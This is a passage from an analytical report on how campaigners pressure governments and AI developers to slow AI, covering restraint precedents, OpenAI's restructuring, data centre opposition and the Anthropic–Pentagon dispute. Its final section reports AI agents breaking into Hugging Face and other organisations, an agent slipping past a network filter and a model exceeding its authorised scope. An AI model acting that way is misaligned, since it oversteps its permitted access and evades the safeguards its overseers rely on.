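| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

Harrison concludes that geopolitical incentives are not overriding, but judging by his estimates, they seem to matter a great deal. The midpoints of these estimates average about 47 points for the top three cases, none of which involves military power, and about 9 for the bottom three, in which states limited or gave up nuclear weapons.

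Those cases also fit the premise better than Harrison acknowledges. Swedish leaders gave up their programme partly because they thought a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989, but they were campaigning against testing. Kazakhstan gave up its inherited arsenal after the United States offered money, technical help and diplomatic attention. Protest may have helped in both countries, but neither government gave up something its leaders still considered vital.

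Harrison says he spent two to four hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests himself. He looked only for technologies that somebody had restrained, so his list can't show how often protesters failed.

Critics object that policymakers never saw these technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness, and that their makers could spend less on lobbying than AI companies can. They think AI is more like the railways. The objection is a good one for genetically modified crops and for SCoPEx, which was a small university project. It does not fully apply to nuclear weapons, because some Swedish politicians regarded them as essential.

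CFCs offer a more useful contrast. Harrison cites an estimate that restricting them would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it about $3.5 trillion in benefits from prevented skin cancers, even if no other country had acted. The chemical company DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes. American officials therefore had an interest in restricting CFCs whatever other countries did. Few officials now seem to believe that the next generation of AI models would probably escape everyone's control. If they came to believe it, they might see AI in the same way, and even a unilateral pause would then look sensible.

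The argument from competition is convincing against a unilateral pause, but it may not apply to a verified slowdown and hardly applies to research on verification. A prohibition on superintelligence falls somewhere between these cases. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Trump and his officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. They may therefore hear a call to ban a future system as a call to ban the whole industry.

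### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Advocates disagree about whether to ask for a ban. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest, argues that a movement's radical wing can help its moderates by drawing attention to the issue. Her main example, reported in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the group, and it admitted that it had not achieved its goals. But Rogers's organisation credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

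Energy prices also soared that winter, which would have drawn attention to insulation even without the campaign. More importantly, Insulate Britain used radical tactics to press a modest demand, so its results are fairly weak evidence about the superintelligence statement, which makes a radical demand through a petition, a very mild tactic.

The writer Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would harm AI safety. He worries that it would push misguided proposals and that the public would associate reasonable organisations with people it regards as cranks. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist said to belong to the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but moderates can't control who joins a movement. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US worries instead that AI could split Americans by party, as climate change did.

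A radical demand can also discredit modest ones without anyone breaking the law. The Townsend Plan's opponents used its promise of $200 a month against bills for much smaller pensions. An AI company could likewise portray every audit requirement as a step towards a ban. Mullen and Rice's signatures on the superintelligence statement make this somewhat harder.

The record in AI so far is ambiguous. California adopted SB 53 three weeks before the statement appeared, so the statement can't have helped. The White House accord came a little over two weeks after Amodei asked for a slowdown, and officials may have wanted a mild measure to relieve pressure for a stronger one. But the hacking incidents had created the same pressure, and Amodei, as the head of a large AI company, doesn't represent the radical wing of a protest movement. To separate these explanations, researchers would need officials'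 accounts of why they proposed the accord. Violence would probably hurt moderates badly, while polite calls for a ban could help or hurt them.

### Persuading officials or mobilising voters

Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at a British think tank, accepts that governments may have little interest in safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, she suggests three responses: make better arguments for safety, prepare policies for when interest returns, and find proposals that also serve officials' other goals. For example, a government that monitors AI capabilities learns about both dangers and commercial opportunities. She insists that the shared benefit must be genuine.

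Her approach suits campaigns whose demands align with state interests, which the demand for a slowdown does not. An advocate who offers only what officials already want may never ask for one. Gains won this way have also been fragile. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union delayed much of its AI Act.

Other groups have tried to put electoral pressure on politicians who refuse. In October 2026 Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). This is assertive action in Edwin Amenta's sense, and it suits the public mood. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans said that technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. But that result doesn't measure support for a slowdown, and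 the nuclear freeze campaign lost despite similar poll numbers.

Some members of Congress now make the radical demand themselves. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. NDTV reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. The bill would restrict only the United States, so the argument from competition applies to it in full, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. One banking executive told NDTV that models would keep improving through 2028 anyway because of data centres already under construction.

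For now, voters have even less influence over a slowdown by treaty, because presidents negotiate treaties and Trump has two more years in office. Until he leaves, campaigners' best hope of an agreement is probably to convince his administration that uncontrolled AI threatens American security. They would have to work with officials who have already refused them, though pressure from voters might make those officials more willing to listen.

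China's agreement would be just as necessary, and campaigners can hardly organise there. Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He risks little by saying so while Washington refuses to slow down, and a country that is behind has more to gain if the leading country pauses. American campaigners can't threaten Xi's hold on power, so China would join only if its own officials decided that a slowdown served their interests.

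## Public-interest pressure on AI developers

Campaigners who can't persuade the US or Chinese government to slow AI development can turn to the companies. OpenAI could stop a training run tomorrow without a treaty or a new law. But it could also restart the run the next day, and a company can usually take back a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

### What a company has to lose

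A company needs customers, staff, investors and permits, and it wants to stay out of court. Campaigners can put pressure on it through any of these without persuading a majority of the public. A government can often ignore opponents of a policy who make up only 5% of voters, but an AI developer that lost the most skilled 5% of its engineers would be in serious trouble.

The state affects how well these threats work. It may help campaigners, for example when a prosecutor investigates the company. It may stay out of the dispute, or side with the company and override local objections. It can also punish a company for accepting a limit that campaigners favour, as the US defence department did to Anthropic in 2026.

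Competition also limits what a company will concede. A developer that turns down one contract loses only that contract, but one that stops training while its competitors continue risks falling behind them, as a country would if it paused alone. Campaigns against companies therefore tend to do better when they can get the same concession from every competitor.

### Boycotts and pledges on caged hens

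Most boycotts fail. *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (Friedman, 1985) examined 90 boycotts and classified about a quarter as at least partly successful. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that media attention made companies more likely to give in, especially if they were already in difficulty. Both studies covered only recorded boycotts, so the success rate of all attempts is probably lower.

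Animal welfare groups have done much better with a narrower method. They privately ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they protest at its restaurants and run embarrassing advertisements. Once it agrees, they praise it and move on to a competitor, which now has less reason to fear being undercut. Companies have made more than 2,000 such pledges worldwide.

Compliance is harder to judge. The Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind many of these campaigns, reported in 2023 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges that had fallen due. That figure gives every company equal weight, however many eggs it sells. If nine small chains keep their pledges and a tenth that sells as many eggs as the nine combined does not, 90% of the pledges have been kept but only half the eggs have become cage-free. In the United States, the cage-free share of laying hens rose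 from roughly a tenth in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024, well short of what the pledges required. State laws, such as California's ban on selling eggs from caged hens, caused some of that rise.

Pledges that cost more have fared worse. Many companies also promised to use slower-growing breeds of chicken, which cost noticeably more to raise. KFC abandoned that promise in Britain in 2024.

Like these food companies, AI developers have well-known brands, and their customers can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes. Only a handful of developers lead the field, so campaigners don't need 2,000 pledges. But an auditor can inspect a henhouse much more easily than a training run, and a serious limit on training would cost a developer far more than better eggs cost a restaurant. The egg campaigns are therefore decent evidence that companies will make cheap, checkable changes under pressure,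 but weak evidence that a developer would pause.

### Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had unusually good legal leverage over OpenAI because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit. American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. The attorneys general with authority over OpenAI were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it had its headquarters.

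In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and other groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the conversion.

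OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, and credited the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. That October, both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed with conditions.

| What campaigners wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Control by the nonprofit | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety ahead of profit | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission; a safety committee can halt a release |
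| An independent nonprofit board | Partly: at least two of its directors may not also sit on the company's board |
| Full value for the charity's assets | About 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares later |
| A cap on investors' profits | No cap |

The campaigners won part of what they asked for and probably had some influence, though the attorneys general had a legal duty to examine OpenAI's restructuring plan anyway, and Elon Musk was already suing to stop it. The attorneys general had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed an agreement more urgently than they did. SoftBank, its main new investor, could halve a $40 billion funding round if the company didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

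The demand also threatened no core interest of either state. It might have if OpenAI had left California, but Bonta said the concessions he had secured included a commitment to stay. Meanwhile, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena the communications of several critics, including Encode. Responding to a subpoena can take up weeks of a small nonprofit's time, while a large company needs very little money to issue one.

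It is too early to say how effective the conditions will be. On paper, the safety committee's power to halt a release is stronger than anything in California's SB 53. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board and may see little difference between the two jobs.

Attorneys general have since targeted OpenAI's products as well. Eight states sued the company in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an AP report published by Boston 25 News. New York's new law on companion chatbots also lets the state attorney general seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Campaigners may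 therefore find more officials willing to sue. Such cases suit complaints about harm that has already happened to identifiable people, and it would be much harder to sue over a catastrophe that a future model might cause.

### Data centres and divided authority

Local opponents of data centres have blocked more AI-related construction than any AI safety group. They usually object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and many have never campaigned before. By early October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

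On 3 November, voters favoured limiting data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Seventeen of the 40 results were full or partial bans, and only three were moratoriums. Nine had no legal force, and four came from Wilmington, Ohio, where voters refused to rezone four parcels of land. The result is still one-sided, but questions usually reach the ballot only where people already care about them, so 40 out of 41 doesn't show how often opposition to data centres succeeds in general.

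Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks data center projects that face protests. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025) reported that 66% of the protested projects it was tracking had been blocked or delayed that quarter. The number of blocked or delayed projects then rose sharply, to at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). By the end of March there were 833 active opposition groups, up from 396 three months earlier, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Developers may have begun to avoid hostile towns, or the first quarter may have been exceptional.

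These totals overstate what protesters achieved, because they count a project that opens six months late the same as one that is cancelled. Many projects would also have been late without any protest. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the 140 American data centres due in 2026 would open late or never open, partly because of power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. Developers can also build elsewhere. If ten towns each reject a project and six of those projects move to the next county, the totals include ten wins for opponents, but only four projects were stopped.

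The federal government wants more data centres built in the US. President Trump ordered agencies to speed up their permits in July 2025, and said on 20 November 2026 that he wouldn't let American companies build them abroad (The Vanguard USA, *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*, 2026). But he doesn't control local zoning. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants in disputes over data centres. In the states the interviewees know best, including Indiana and Ohio, the decision often rests with local elected officials, who can refuse to rezone a site. State governments influence those officials through tax policy and can sometimes override them. Ohio's tax break for data centres cost the state $11.6 billion in 2025, 11 times the original projection.

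A single county that turns down a data centre also hardly affects America's position against China, much as cancelling one nuclear plant at Plogoff left the French programme intact. This probably explains why opponents win so often against an industry that the president considers vital. It also implies that the government will resist them more strongly if the local bans start to add up.

State politicians have tried to satisfy both sides. In May 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ruled out a flat moratorium. In July she ordered a one-year pause on data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, and later made it central to her re-election campaign. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that voters supported the pause by two to one, though only 2% of likely voters called data centres their most important issue. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members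 include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred her order to a tougher bill that the legislature had passed in June. Hochul may have ordered the pause partly to avoid a more lasting restriction. Trump condemned even her order (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*).

The Trump administration can also get round local refusals by approving data centres on federal land. In Boulder City, Nevada, planners recommended rejecting a data centre on city land in May. The developer had also applied to the federal Bureau of Land Management to build on nearby federal land where it had planned a solar farm, and in June the bureau agreed without a new environmental review. An appeals board halted the approval in September, and in October it went back to the bureau for reconsideration, according to an opinion article, KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public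 Land* (2026). Nearly 71% of the city's voters then rejected data centres on a large area of city land, but their vote doesn't bind the bureau. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that at least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bans on data centres on public land. Trump could veto any such ban.

The courts are another risk. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use, which is why most local governments prefer a moratorium. Developers have started to sue, with some early success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled* (2026). Some in the industry, including an AT&T executive quoted in Saxena's *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (2026),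 would like federal permitting rules to displace state ones.

The federal position is less strict than it looks in that it lets communities bargain with developers. Trump told them to do so in November: "They have plenty of money. Take it." Bargaining can probably help a town that wants lower bills or a new school, and its demand would then roughly align with federal policy, but it can't help a town that wants no data centre at all. Neither demand changes how a company trains or tests its models, so AI safety groups that hope for the movement's support would have to persuade its members to care about something else.

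### Google staff and Project Maven

Employees have more influence over a company's military work than local residents do, at least while those employees are hard to replace. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

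The protesters won their stated demand within a few months, and Google probably would not have left Project Maven without them. They had much less influence on the Pentagon, which kept the capability by continuing the project with other contractors.

The win at Google didn't last either. In 2024 the company fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. By then, management had become less afraid of its staff after large layoffs across the industry, and military contracts had become more respectable after Russia invaded Ukraine. Companies can drop such pledges when conditions change, unless a law or contract binds them.

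### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused to make its model, Claude, available to the Pentagon for "all lawful uses". They objected to two uses, mass surveillance and the fully autonomous weapons that campaigners want a treaty to restrict. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter in support. Although this wasn't a civil society campaign, it is useful evidence of what may happen when a developer adopts a limit that campaigners want and the security services don't.

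After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement.

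Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases for contractors to face legal trouble over using Claude.

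The two rulings are less contradictory than they seem because they applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law at issue in California applied only if Anthropic had a bad motive, and neither court thought it did. The appeals court held that the law in its case required only a reasonable concern about risk. It accepted that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and noted that Claude had already declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

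The dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a state interest from a grudge. Any defence ministry wants equipment that works when soldiers need it, so the concern about refusals is plausible. But when the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, worth up to $200 million, the company already restricted military uses. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, told the appeals court in October that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Officials seem to have objected mainly to a supplier deciding how they could use its product, and might have resisted almost any limit that a supplier set.

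Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

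So far Anthropic has kept its limits, and the consequences have been bearable. Its shares began trading the day before Michael's interview, at a valuation that his interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might well have given in. The former officials warned that companies will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. As with Project Maven, the refusal didn't keep the technology from the military, which had other suppliers.

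### Why developers paused in 2026

Since 2023, campaigners had been asking developers to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused briefly and partially in August and September 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India. Astra is OpenAI's GPT-6 model. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

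| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
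| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had slipped past a network filter on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Each date is the day a company announced its decision or the press reported it. Accounts of the late September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

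Security incidents best explain when the labs paused. The 2023 letter produced no pause at any major lab. Two rivals later held back work within weeks of discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. A company has good reasons to stop in that situation even without a campaign, since it doesn't want its own agents acting uncontrolled on its network. The employees' letter of 28 July came shortly before the first pause but hadn't asked for one.

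Legal exposure probably contributed to the pauses. Breaking into another company's systems can lead to lawsuits and criminal charges, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the leading labs before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, so pauses that look voluntary may partly be compliance. But the law's penalties are trivial for OpenAI, and the eight-state lawsuit came after the pauses and concerned a different problem.

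The companies' own judgement seems to explain how much they stopped and for how long. According to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI restarted its largest run after less than a month and began releasing Astra six days later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for businesses. Export controls had also forced Anthropic to suspend two models, so not every delay was voluntary.

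Campaigners may have had an indirect effect. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings, which made it harder for OpenAI to play the incident down. Laws that campaigners had supported required companies to report serious incidents. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the public would have known about the attack anyway.

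Internal records from August would show what OpenAI's executives were worried about when they stopped the training. The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission have both opened investigations that could obtain those records.
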